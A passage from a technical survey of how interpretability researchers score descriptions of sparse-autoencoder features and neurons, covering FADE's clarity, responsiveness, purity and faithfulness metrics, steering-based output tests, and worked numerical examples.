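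Another problem is that the generated text may contain the real trigger by accident. A judge model that writes sentences about "affection for pets" will mention cats and dogs in most of them. If the feature activates on the words "cat" and "dog", clarity will be high even though the feature has nothing to do with affection. Near misses would help only if the judge model wrote about someone who dislikes cats.

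### When the feature is at fault

Low clarity is also ambiguous, because the description may be bad or the feature may activate on only some of the text it should. For the SAE feature that activates on only some uses of "self", Puri and colleagues infer that the description leaves out a crucial part of the concept, but there may be no further pattern to describe.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two possibilities by leaving out the description. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. For each SAE feature, they collect 15 examples, ten from the top of the activation range and five spread more widely, each with ten tokens of context on either side of the activating token. GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new texts like these examples, and the feature's sensitivity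 score is the share of the new texts that activate it.

Tian and colleagues also tried giving the model an automatically written description alongside the examples. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. They also found that one request for ten texts gave more varied results than several independent requests. FADE's 15 separate requests may therefore produce similar sentences, which deleting duplicates wouldn't remove.

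Most features had high sensitivity, but some did not. Tian and colleagues tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 activated on no more than a fifth. So a feature can activate on text with a clear pattern and still fail to activate on many other examples of that pattern.

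A new text might fail to activate a feature because it isn't similar enough to the feature's activating examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with those examples, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating text. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The sample is small, but it is fairly good evidence that the failures were due to the features and not the texts.

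The test has no control text, so a feature that activated on everything would get a perfect score. Frequent activation doesn't seem to explain the results, since sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature activates (−0.06).

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, both among Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 to a million features and across seven other SAE variants. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates in its place.

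For the comparison across widths, Tian and colleagues excluded features that had too few activating examples or often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. They say that the filter may favour simpler features, so the averages may be too high, especially for the widest SAEs.

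These results suggest a second explanation for the lower clarity that Puri and colleagues found in larger SAEs. They attributed it to the difficulty of describing finer concepts, but the features may also be less reliable. Running both tests on the same feature would help separate these explanations. If the feature activates on nine of ten texts written from its examples but only two of ten written from its description, the description needs more work. If it activates on two of ten in both cases, rewriting the description probably won't help much.

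## Rating ordinary text against the description

Clarity measures whether text generated from a description activates the feature, but not what else activates it. FADE's responsiveness and purity scores use ordinary text instead. The judge model rates how clearly each sentence expresses the description, and the evaluator compares these ratings with the feature's activations. Responsiveness compares activations on matching sentences with those on all the others, while purity depends only on which sentences activate the feature most strongly.

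### How FADE chooses and rates the sentences

Rating the whole evaluation dataset would be too expensive. Its 5.4 million sentences contain about 138 million tokens, which would cost about $21 per description at $0.15 per million tokens, the GPT-4o mini price that Puri and colleagues use. They instead rate 500 sentences per feature, for about $0.003.

A random 500 would be of little use for most SAE features. If a feature activates on one sentence in 200, only two or three of the 500 would activate it. FADE therefore chooses sentences by their activation. It takes 50 from the strongest activations and divides the other 450 equally among four bands:

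| Part of the dataset, ranked by activation | Sentences in it | Sentences sampled | Sentences that each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | Not specified | 50 | Not specified |
| Top 5% | 272,000 | About 112 | 2,400 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 1.09 million | About 112 | 9,700 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.36 million | About 112 | 12,100 |
| Bottom half | 2.72 million | About 112 | 24,200 |

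The bands suit neurons, which take a different value on almost every sentence, but they work less well for SAE features. For the feature that activates on one sentence in 200, the three lower bands contain only zeros, and 90% of the top band is zeros too. The sample would have about 61 sentences that activate the feature, 50 of them from the very top, and about 439 that don't. Weak and medium activations hardly appear, so a description that is right only about the strongest activations can still get high scores.

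The judge model rates 15 sentences at a time on FADE's three-point scale. FADE counts sentences rated 2 as matching and those rated 0 as non-matching, and discards those rated 1.

Under the prompt, the rater gives the lower number when in doubt. A sentence on the border between 1 and 2 therefore gets a 1 and drops out, while one on the border between 0 and 1 gets a 0 and stays in as non-matching text. If a sentence rated 0 in this way strongly activates the feature, it lowers purity even though it is somewhat related to the description.

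If fewer than 15 sentences get a 2, FADE draws another 500 in the same way. A description that is right about the strongest activations rarely needs the second draw, because the top 50 supply enough matches. A wrong description of a concept found in one of every 1,000 sentences would match only about one sentence across both draws. Puri and colleagues give no rule for that case, in which the score would depend on one sentence and be nearly useless.

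### Two scores from the same ratings

Responsiveness is the same absolute Gini coefficient as clarity, but it compares matching sentences, rather than generated ones, with non-matching sentences as controls.

Purity is a standard measure called average precision. The evaluator ranks the rated sentences by activation and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of the sentences so far that match the description, and recall is the share of all the matching sentences that have already appeared. Then

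purity = Σ (r_j − r_(j−1)) × p_j

where r_j and p_j are the recall and precision at the j-th activation threshold. Recall only goes up when a matching sentence appears, so if no two sentences tie, purity is simply the mean of the precision at each matching sentence. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall at one threshold. Average precision uses every possible threshold, so nobody has to decide how strong an activation must be to count.

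Suppose four matching sentences activate a feature at 9, 7, 5 and 4. Of 100 non-matching sentences, three activate it at 10, 8 and 6, and the other 97 leave it at zero.

To compute responsiveness, pair each of the 4 matching sentences with each of the 100 non-matching ones, which gives 400 pairs. The matching sentence rated 9 scores higher than 99 of the non-matching sentences, the one rated 7 scores higher than 98, and the ones rated 5 and 4 each score higher than 97. The matching sentence therefore scores higher in 391 pairs, and responsiveness is 2 × 391 / 400 − 1 = 0.955.

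Purity depends only on the seven sentences that activate the feature. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with ten times as much non-matching text in the same proportions, so there are ten non-matching sentences at each of the activations 10, 8 and 6, and 970 at zero.

| Activation | Matches the description? | Precision with 100 non-matching sentences | Precision with 1,000 non-matching sentences |
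|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | | |
| 9 | Yes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 8 | No | | |
| 7 | Yes | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/22 = 0.09 |
| 6 | No | | |
| 5 | Yes | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/33 = 0.09 |
| 4 | Yes | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/34 = 0.12 |
| **Purity** | | **0.52** | **0.10** |

With 100 non-matching sentences, responsiveness is close to perfect and purity is mediocre. Responsiveness is high because most non-matching sentences have zero activation, so a matching sentence nearly always has a higher one. Purity is lower because three of the seven sentences that activate the feature are unrelated to the description, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the feature to find the concept.

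With 1,000 non-matching sentences, responsiveness is still 0.955, because the matching sentence ranks higher in 3,910 of 4,000 pairs, the same share as before. Purity falls to 0.10 because precision depends on counts, and 30 non-matching sentences now activate the feature while there are still only four matching sentences.

The kind of text the evaluator adds also matters, because irrelevant text easily inflates responsiveness. If all 900 extra sentences had left the feature at zero, purity would have stayed at 0.52 and responsiveness would have risen to 0.996.

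### Comparing purity between studies

The effect of the mix on precision has a simple formula. If a share m of the sample matches the description, and a threshold lets through a share t of the matching sentences and a share f of the others, then

precision = t × m / (t × m + f × (1 − m))

Suppose 80% of the matching sentences and 10% of the others are above the threshold. For the same feature and description, precision is 0.89 if half of the sample matches and 0.47 if a tenth does.

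Purity scores from studies that sample differently are therefore not comparable. *Semantic Regexes* measures responsiveness and purity on 50 activating and 50 random examples per feature. Of the activating examples, 10 come from the strongest activations and 40 from FADE's four percentile ranges. The random examples are ones that Neuronpedia stores for other features. So half of the sample activates the feature, compared with about an eighth in FADE for a feature that activates on one sentence in 200. A purity of 0.8 in *Semantic Regexes* could easily be worse than 0.6 in FADE.

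The baseline for purity also depends on the sample and the description, even for the same feature. A description unrelated to the feature gets a responsiveness of about 0 in any sample, but its purity is about equal to the share of the sample that matches it. That share is 0.04 when four of 104 sentences match, and nearly 1 for "text in English", which matches almost every sentence.

Comparisons within one study are safer. Among neurons in Gemma-2-2b, Puri and colleagues found that layer 12 had the lowest averages, with a responsiveness of 0.54 and a purity of 0.43, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 in layer 20. They examined 50 randomly chosen features from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic, which is some evidence that the scores measure something real.

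Neuronpedia's descriptions for the SAE with about 65,000 features have an average purity of 0.56, but few of them are near that average. The distribution has two peaks, one of accurate descriptions with high purity and one of inaccurate descriptions with very low purity.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels checks

The two sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues show how well responsiveness and purity detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels check removes half of the correct labels at random, and the extra-labels check doubles the number of labels.

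For each feature, Oikarinen and colleagues record whether the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if this happens for over 90% of features in every test.

They ran the checks on real neurons in eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2 models. They also simulated ideal neurons that activate exactly when the concept is present, at five frequencies, from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

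Oikarinen and colleagues mostly treat the description as a prediction of the activation, whereas FADE treats the activation as a prediction of the concept. FADE's responsiveness therefore corresponds to their "inverse AUC", and its purity to their "inverse AUPRC". Their plain AUPRC is also an average precision and passes both checks, but it isn't purity.

The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the score fell.

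| Measure | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Passes |
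| Inverse AUPRC (purity) | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | Borderline |
| Inverse AUC (responsiveness) | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | Fails missing labels |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | Fails missing labels |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | Fails extra labels |
| Correlation on top-activating and random text | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | Fails extra labels |
| Match with top-activating text only | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Fails extra labels |

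Plain accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation fail both checks because the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron dominate the score. Cosine similarity passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues prefer Pearson correlation because adding a constant to every activation can badly distort cosine similarity without changing anything important about the neuron.

Real descriptions go wrong in meaningful ways, so removing and adding labels at random imitates them only crudely. To see whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on an image classifier using real categories, such as a subclass or superclass of the correct concept. The results were nearly the same.

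### Why responsiveness fails and purity nearly passes

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal feature that activates on a share g of all text, simple algebra gives the loss in each of FADE's scores, counting ties as half a win:

| | Half of the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of responsiveness | g / (2 − g) | 0.5 |
| Loss of purity | 0.5 | 0.5 − g |

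When half of the labels are missing, half of the text that activates the feature counts as non-matching. This text ties with the matching text, but it is a tiny part of all the non-matching text, so responsiveness hardly changes. If the concept appears in 1% of sentences, a description that leaves out half of it still gets a responsiveness of 0.995, but it gets a purity of only 0.5 because half of the activating sentences don't match.

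When there are twice as many labels, the feature is zero on half of the matching text, and both scores fall by about 0.5 if the concept is rare. Purity misses the problem only for very common concepts. If a concept appears in half of all text, doubling its labels makes nearly all text match, so purity is nearly 1 for the same reason as with "text in English". The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues agree with these formulas, and inverse AUPRC failed in them only when the concept appeared in half of all text.

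Results from real models also fit this pattern. In GPT-2 XL, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the output neurons for 500 common tokens. Removing half of the labels lowered inverse AUC for only 29% of these neurons, but lowered inverse AUPRC for 98%. Inverse AUC passed both checks on a dataset of bird photographs in which every concept appears in at least 5% of the images.

So responsiveness alone favours narrow descriptions, and FADE's published results show signs of this. One baseline that Puri and colleagues tested uses TF-IDF to list words that are common in a feature's activating text but uncommon elsewhere. These lists are often too narrow. They had higher average responsiveness than Neuronpedia's descriptions of the same SAE features (0.72 vs. 0.67) but lower purity (0.53 vs. 0.60).

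The two checks don't reveal that purity separates correct descriptions from incorrect ones less reliably than Pearson correlation does. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose concepts they already knew, scored every neuron against every candidate description, and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, inverse AUPRC averaged 0.69 and inverse AUC 0.76, compared with 0.88 for Pearson correlation.

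Inverse AUPRC scored above 0.999 on the output neurons of an image classifier, but its score fell to 0.11 when the researchers added broader categories and neurons for them. This is probably because a neuron for beagles also activates a little on other dogs, so all the dogs rank above everything else and the description "dog" scores nearly as high as "beagle".

The same could happen in FADE with neurons that respond weakly to related text. It should be less common with SAE features, which are exactly zero on most text. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output neurons may differ from those in the middle of a model, so the exact averages may not carry over.

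### What FADE's sample hides

The simulated checks assume that the evaluator rates random text, which FADE doesn't do. Take the SAE feature that activates on one sentence in 200, and suppose that it activates equally strongly each time. One description of it is too narrow and matches only half of the activating sentences, chosen at random. Another is too broad and matches all of them plus an equal number of sentences that leave the feature at zero. The expected scores depend heavily on the sample:

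| Sample | Too narrow: responsiveness | Too narrow: purity | Too broad: responsiveness | Too broad: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| FADE's 500 sentences | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 activating and 50 random examples | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On random text, responsiveness penalises the broad description but not the narrow one. On the mix of text that *Semantic Regexes* uses, it penalises the narrow description but not the broad one, so that paper correctly describes responsiveness as a test that penalises narrow descriptions. On FADE's sample, it barely penalises either.

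The broad description scores well in FADE because the sample contains few of its false positives. All of the roughly 61 sentences in the sample that activate the feature match the description. Sentences that match without activating the feature make up one in 200 of the dataset, so only about two appear among the other 439. OpenAI's mix of top-activating and random text has the same bias, which is why Pearson correlation passes the extra-labels check on random text but fails it on that mix.

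This probably helps explain why "belt" does well on responsiveness and purity as a description of the "under someone's belt" feature. Most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, but such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so few would reach the judge model. Puri and colleagues attribute the result to the closeness of the wording, but the sampling may matter as much.

FADE can still detect very broad descriptions. If a description of the same feature matched a tenth of all other text, its responsiveness would be about 0.58 and its purity about 0.67. Puri and colleagues report an SAE feature whose overly broad description had low responsiveness and low purity.

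Oikarinen and colleagues point out that an evaluator can oversample strong activations and then correct for the bias. FADE could do this by weighting each sentence by the number of sentences it represents, so a sentence from the bottom half would count ten times as much as one from the top 5%. FADE's formulas have no such weights. With them, the broad description would get a responsiveness of about 0.5, but this score would depend mainly on the two or so matching sentences with zero activation, so it would vary a lot between samples. It might be better to search the dataset for sentences that match the description, whatever their activation, and add those to the sample.

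### Missing labels in generated text

Clarity is a better test for broad descriptions, and "belt" scores poorly on it. But tests on generated text have a labeling problem, which Oikarinen and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Control sentences that contain the concept by chance still count as non-matching. The data can therefore be missing some concept labels before anyone computes a score, as if the missing-labels check had already been applied.

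For this reason, evaluators who use generated text tend to choose measures that fail the missing-labels check, such as inverse AUC or the difference in mean activation. The wrong labels hardly affect these measures, so clarity stayed at 0.99 in the earlier example where 1% of the control sentences contained the concept. With 150 generated sentences, average precision would be only about 0.003 in the same example, because the generated sentences would be mixed in with 54,000 control sentences that count as mistakes.

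However, such measures also don't detect when a description is too narrow, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have a model label all the text, including the controls. The other is to combine a score from generated text with one from ordinary text, as Huang and colleagues did with F1.

In simulations, Oikarinen and colleagues combined pairs of measures by taking their harmonic mean. Pairs usually passed both checks when each measure made up for the other's weakness, as with AUC and inverse AUC, but still failed when the measures shared a weakness. Clarity and responsiveness are both Gini coefficients that treat the activation as a prediction of the concept, so they share a weakness, and averaging them would still favour narrow descriptions. Purity is the only one of FADE's input-side scores that reliably drops when a description leaves out part of what activates the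 feature.

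## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

Clarity, responsiveness and purity all concern the subject model's input. To test whether a description is also right about the feature's effect on the output, an evaluator has to change the feature and see how the output changes. FADE's faithfulness score, the output-based test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and DAFI's output score all do this. They change the feature in different ways and compare the results with different things, so the same description can pass one test and fail another.

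### How FADE computes faithfulness

Puri and colleagues draw 50 random sentences from the Pile and have the subject model continue each one for 30 tokens. They do this seven times per feature, multiplying its activation by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. The judge model then rates how clearly each of the 350 continuations expresses the description. It sees only the 30 new tokens, so a sentence that already mentioned the concept doesn't count as a match.

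For a neuron, the factor multiplies the neuron's activation on each token. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 switches the neuron off, and negative factors allow for neurons that represent a concept by activating below their usual level. Multiplying the current activation would do nothing to most SAE features on most text, because their activation is zero. Puri and colleagues therefore multiply each SAE feature's highest activation in the dataset, so a factor of 1 sets the feature to that maximum.

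The evaluator then works out the share of continuations that match the description at each factor. If R_0 is the share at a factor of zero and R_max is the largest share at any factor,

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

Suppose that an evaluator tests the description "violins" on an SAE feature and gets these results:

| Factor | −50 | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
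| Matching continuations, out of 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Share | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The largest share is 0.40 and the share with the feature switched off is 0.04, so faithfulness is (0.40 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 0.375. Dividing by 0.96 adjusts for the 4% of continuations that mention violins even with the feature off, which steering can't improve on. A score of 1 means that for at least one factor, every continuation matched.

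With only 50 continuations, the score is imprecise. A share of 20 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.54, which corresponds to a faithfulness between 0.24 and 0.52.

The formula also breaks down for very common concepts. If the description is "text in English", perhaps 48 of the 50 continuations match with the feature switched off. One more match at any other factor then gives a score of 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. If all 50 match with the feature off, the score is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

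### What one matching continuation is worth

Each continuation changes the share by 0.02, so if none match with the feature switched off, a single match at any of the other six factors gives a faithfulness of 0.02.

Some of those matches will happen by chance. The Pile contains a lot of medicine, law and code, so a description that involves any of these will occasionally fit a continuation whatever the feature does. Using the largest of six shares makes this worse, because any of the six could be high by chance.

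To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that steering has no influence on the concept, which appears in 1% of continuations, and that the continuations at each factor are independent. Each factor then averages 0.5 matches, but the highest of the six counts averages about 1.5, so the expected faithfulness is about 0.02. If the concept appears in only 0.2% of continuations, the expected score is still about 0.009.

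Puri and colleagues report these averages for neurons in Gemma-2-2b:

| Layer | Average faithfulness | Equivalent number of extra matches in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 1.25 |

Chance alone could produce averages this small, so they are not good evidence that steering single neurons affects the described concept. They don't rule out an effect either, since an average of 0.011 could come from 11 neurons in every thousand with perfect scores and the rest scoring zero. The estimate for chance assumes that the model generates different text at each factor. If the model always picks the most likely next token, steering a neuron that has no effect will produce the same text every time, and the neuron will score exactly 0.

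The average for SAE features in layer 20 of the same model is about 0.17, or eight or nine extra matches in 50. Chance can't explain this, because even if a concept appeared in a tenth of all continuations, a feature with no effect would be expected to score only about 0.06.

Some of the gap between neurons (0.01) and SAE features (0.17) could come from the steering rule, which multiplies a neuron's current activation by 50 but sets an SAE feature to 50 times its peak. A neuron that reaches 5 on its own concept might be at 0.02 on a random sentence, so steering would raise it only to 1, a fifth of its peak. Steering both to multiples of their own peaks would make the comparison fairer.

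### The threshold and the reported averages

Faithfulness takes more compute than any other FADE score, because the subject model has to generate up to 10,500 new tokens for each steered feature. FADE therefore skips the faithfulness test unless clarity and responsiveness both reach 0.5. Users can change this threshold, and should probably set it to zero if they are looking for features to steer with.

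The threshold makes the averages harder to interpret, because Puri and colleagues don't specify how the skipped features enter them. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 features reach the threshold and have an average faithfulness of 0.28. If the other 400 count as zero, the average is 0.17. If they are left out, the average is 0.28 but covers only features whose descriptions are already good on the input side. Two sets of descriptions could also reach the threshold on different features, and their averages would then not be comparable.

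There is also an inconsistency in the published figures. Puri and colleagues give the average scores of their own descriptions for the SAE with about 16,000 features in several tables. Clarity, responsiveness and purity are 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69 each time, but faithfulness varies:

| Comparison | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ways of marking activations in the explainer model's prompt | 0.16 |
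| SAE sizes | 0.17 |
| Number of worked examples in the prompt | 0.17 |
| Number of activating sentences in the prompt | 0.18 |
| Baseline methods | 0.21 |

Neuronpedia's descriptions of the same SAE's features also have a faithfulness of 0.17 in the comparison of SAE sizes but 0.21 in the comparison with baselines, while their other three scores are the same in both comparisons. The paper doesn't explain the difference in faithfulness.

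Small differences in faithfulness between tables mean little. Differences within one table are probably more reliable, but many of them are no larger than the unexplained gap between tables. For example, the descriptions by Puri and colleagues average 0.17 for the smaller SAE and 0.15 for the larger one. Adding worked examples to the explainer model's prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 with no clear trend. The very small Llama-3.2-1B did noticeably worse as an explainer model than GPT-4o, at 0.10 compared with 0.17, but it often failed to follow the required output format.

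### Recognising the steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare text written while steering the feature with text written while steering other features, rather than with text from an unsteered model. They give the subject model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and have it continue each one for up to 25 tokens while they hold the feature at a high activation on every token. They repeat this at four strengths, which gives a set of 12 short texts. They make two more sets in the same way by steering random features. The judge model, GPT-4o mini, then has to pick out the set that matches the feature's description.

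The same activation can barely affect the output for one feature and ruin it for another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the strength by its effect. They measure this effect by the KL divergence in next-token probabilities, as Paulo and colleagues do. They average the divergence over the three prompts and adjust each feature's activation until the average reaches a fixed target. All three features then change the model's output by about the same amount, at least at the first token.

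A judge model that guesses will be right a third of the time, so the pass rates need adjusting before they mean much. Suppose that the judge model recognises the text for a share s of the features and guesses for the rest. Then

pass rate = s + (1 − s) / 3

For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to), 49.2% of descriptions written from top-activating text passed. That corresponds to an s of about 0.24, so the judge model recognised the effect for roughly a quarter of the features, and about half of the passes were lucky guesses.

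The best descriptions reached about 66% for features in the residual stream (s of about 0.49) and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers (s between 0.18 and 0.25). Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which may make its features harder to steer.

These pass rates are averages over thousands of features, with margins of error of only about two or three percentage points. A result for one feature is much weaker evidence, so an evaluator interested in a particular feature should repeat the test with new random features each time. A description unrelated to the feature would have only a 1 in 243 chance of passing all of five tests.

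The three-way choice is also easy to pass with an imprecise description, because the judge model only has to find the best match. If the string-and-citrus feature makes the model write about auctions and the two random features make it write about football and software, "Auctions and prices", "money" and "things that happen in a saleroom" should all pass. But a description that fits any text, such as "English words", should do no better than chance because it fits all three sets equally well.

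### Scoring changes in next-token scores

DAFI doesn't ask the subject model to write anything for its output score. Liu and colleagues steer the feature and record how the model's logits change. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Some tokens go up and others go down, and a judge model decides which of them the output description covers. The score is

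output score = coverage − penalty

Coverage is the share of the total increase that comes from tokens the description covers. Penalty is the total decrease for tokens that the description covers but steering suppresses, divided by the same total increase. A description passes at 0.5.

Suppose steering the string-and-citrus feature raises the logits of "auction" by 3.0, "bid" by 2.5, "price" by 2.0, "bidder" by 1.5 and "yesterday" by 1.0, for a total of 10. It also lowers "donate" by 2.0 and "charity" by 1.5.

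| Output description | Coverage | Penalty | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Auctions and prices" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "Anything to do with money" | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "Prices" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Charity" | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| "English words" | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The score distinguishes "Auctions and prices" from the broader "Anything to do with money", which the three-way choice probably wouldn't do. It penalises "Prices" for leaving out most of the effect. But "English words" also passes, and scores higher than "Anything to do with money". The penalty for a vague description depends on how much the feature suppresses, so when a feature suppresses very little, the score barely penalises descriptions that fit everything.

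Liu and colleagues steer the feature in text that activates it, by default at the token with the highest activation. This is closer to the feature's normal role than steering on random sentences or after "I think". For example, steering the business-competition feature that promotes "war" on an open-ended prompt might produce only text about armies, and not phrases like "trade war".

Next-token scores show only the immediate effect of steering. Steering might make a model more sarcastic, or more inclined to write long sentences, without strongly promoting any particular token. Rating whole continuations might detect such changes.

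On 100 features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, DAFI's descriptions had an average output score of 66.7%. Descriptions written in a single attempt, based on the tokens that steering changes most, averaged 27.8%. As with the input scores, this comparison favors DAFI because its agent used the score as feedback to revise the descriptions. On SAE features from another model, Qwen3-1.7B, DAFI's average was 41.7%, below the pass mark. It rose to 49.0% when the agent started with lessons saved from its earlier work on Gemma.

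Liu and colleagues also had a second judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the same evidence. It agreed with their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87.1% of the pass decisions, so about one decision in eight depended on the choice of judge. They compared DAFI's functional scores, but not its output scores, with human ratings.

There is some evidence that DAFI's results are useful for choosing which features to steer. Liu and colleagues had a judge model read DAFI's descriptions and scores for 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and decide which features were worth steering. Steering scores for the selected features were 23.2% higher than for all features, and 30.5% higher than with an earlier filter that uses only outputs. The judge model also saw DAFI's input-side results, so the improvement can't be attributed to the output score alone.

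### What each test controls for

| | FADE's faithfulness | Three-way choice | DAFI's output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where steering happens | Random sentences from the Pile | Three open-ended prompts | Text that activates the feature |
| What the judge model rates | Continuations of 30 tokens | Sets of 12 texts of up to 25 tokens | Tokens whose logits changed |
| Comparison | The same feature at zero | Two random features | Tokens that steering suppresses |
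| Strength | Six fixed multiples, of which the best one counts | Four levels, matched between features by KL divergence | Chosen by the agent |
| Score of a description with no connection to the feature | Slightly above 0 | One third | About 0 |
| Score of a description that fits any text | Unstable | One third | Can pass |

The comparison with a zeroed feature shows how often the concept appears without the feature's help, but not whether the effect is specific to that feature. If strong steering of almost any feature pushed the model into broken text full of symbols and code, a description such as "programming syntax" would score well for many features unrelated to programming. The three-way choice guards against this because the random features would produce the same kind of broken text, and the judge model couldn't tell the sets apart.

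An evaluator could add the same protection to FADE by steering a few random features and rating the resulting continuations against the description. If "programming syntax" scores 0.3 for the feature and 0.25 for the random ones, the description barely distinguishes the feature from random ones. This would also show how much of a low score comes from chance, which matters most for neurons.

Another easy improvement to FADE would be to choose the best factor on 25 of the sentences and compute the score on the other 25. Chance matches that affect the choice of factor would then no longer inflate the score, but the score would be noisier because it would use only 25 sentences.

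### Features that suppress a concept

All three tests work best for features that make a concept more likely. Faithfulness, for instance, counts only increases. In the violin example, two of the 50 continuations mention violins with the feature switched off. A feature that suppresses mentions of violins could lower this to zero, but its faithfulness score would be 0.

FADE's negative factors can sometimes reveal such a feature, because reversing it may make the model write about the concept. If 11 continuations mention violins at a factor of −10, faithfulness is (0.22 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.19. A feature that promotes violins would get the same score if it had the same result at +10. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two features, so evaluators should record which factor gave the largest share.

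The three-way choice only tests the effect of amplifying features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give their explainer model both the tokens a feature promotes and those it suppresses, and acknowledge that they don't distinguish the two. A description could therefore name a concept that the feature suppresses. None of the three sets of texts would contain that concept, so the judge model would have to guess.

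DAFI records the suppressed tokens, so its output score at least shows the direction of the feature's effect. In the earlier example, "Charity" gets −0.35, which suggests that the feature suppresses charity-related words. But a description gets no credit for correctly identifying what the feature suppresses, even when suppression is the feature's main effect.

A better test for suppression would start from text in which the concept is likely to appear, which none of the three tests does. For example, if 40 of 50 continuations of sentences about violins mention violins with the feature switched off and only 10 of 50 do with it switched on, the suppression is obvious.

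### Steering strength and incoherent text

Steering too weakly can hide a real effect, and steering too strongly makes the model write incoherent text. An SAE feature set to 50 times its natural maximum could easily make the model repeat one word. If the model wrote "violin" 30 times, the judge model would probably count this as a match for the concept of violins, so the feature could get a perfect score for incoherent text.

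FADE doesn't check whether the continuations are grammatical or make sense. Puri and colleagues say that a small change to the judge model's prompt might fix this. Until then, evaluators can read some of the continuations at the factor that gave the largest share of matches. If the 20 matches at a factor of 50 in the violin example were just repeated words, the evaluator could use the 11 matches at a factor of 10 instead, and the score would drop from 0.375 to 0.19.

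Matching the KL divergence between features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure the divergence on a single next token, whereas steering continues for up to 25 tokens. Two features with the same divergence on the first token may behave very differently by the tenth, with one producing normal sentences and the other repeating itself. If a random feature produces repeated words that clearly don't fit the description, the judge model can rule it out and then has a one in two chance of guessing correctly.

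Huang and colleagues copied a feature's activation from another prompt. This avoids extreme values because the feature only takes values that it reaches without intervention, but it makes small effects hard to see.

DAFI depends less on coherent text because it uses only the next token, but its agent can adjust the strength, the token position and the prompt. When the output score is low, the agent's instructions suggest replacing the steering prompts or widening the set of token changes, as well as rewriting the description. The agent can therefore improve its score by changing the evidence instead of the description. This is sometimes legitimate, because a badly chosen prompt may hide a real effect. But to compare DAFI fairly with another method, an evaluator should score both methods' final descriptions on the same new prompts at fixed strengths.

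## When a feature's inputs and outputs need different descriptions

An output-side test can show that a description is wrong about a feature's effect, but it doesn't provide a better one. The standard procedure for writing descriptions isn't much help, because the explainer model sees only text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also gave the explainer evidence about the feature's output, and Liu and colleagues had their agent describe inputs and outputs separately. Whether a second description is worth the extra work depends on how often a feature's inputs and outputs differ, and how much a reader loses when one description covers both.

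### Writing descriptions from output evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. Each produces a list of tokens, and the explainer model, GPT-4o mini, writes a description from that list.

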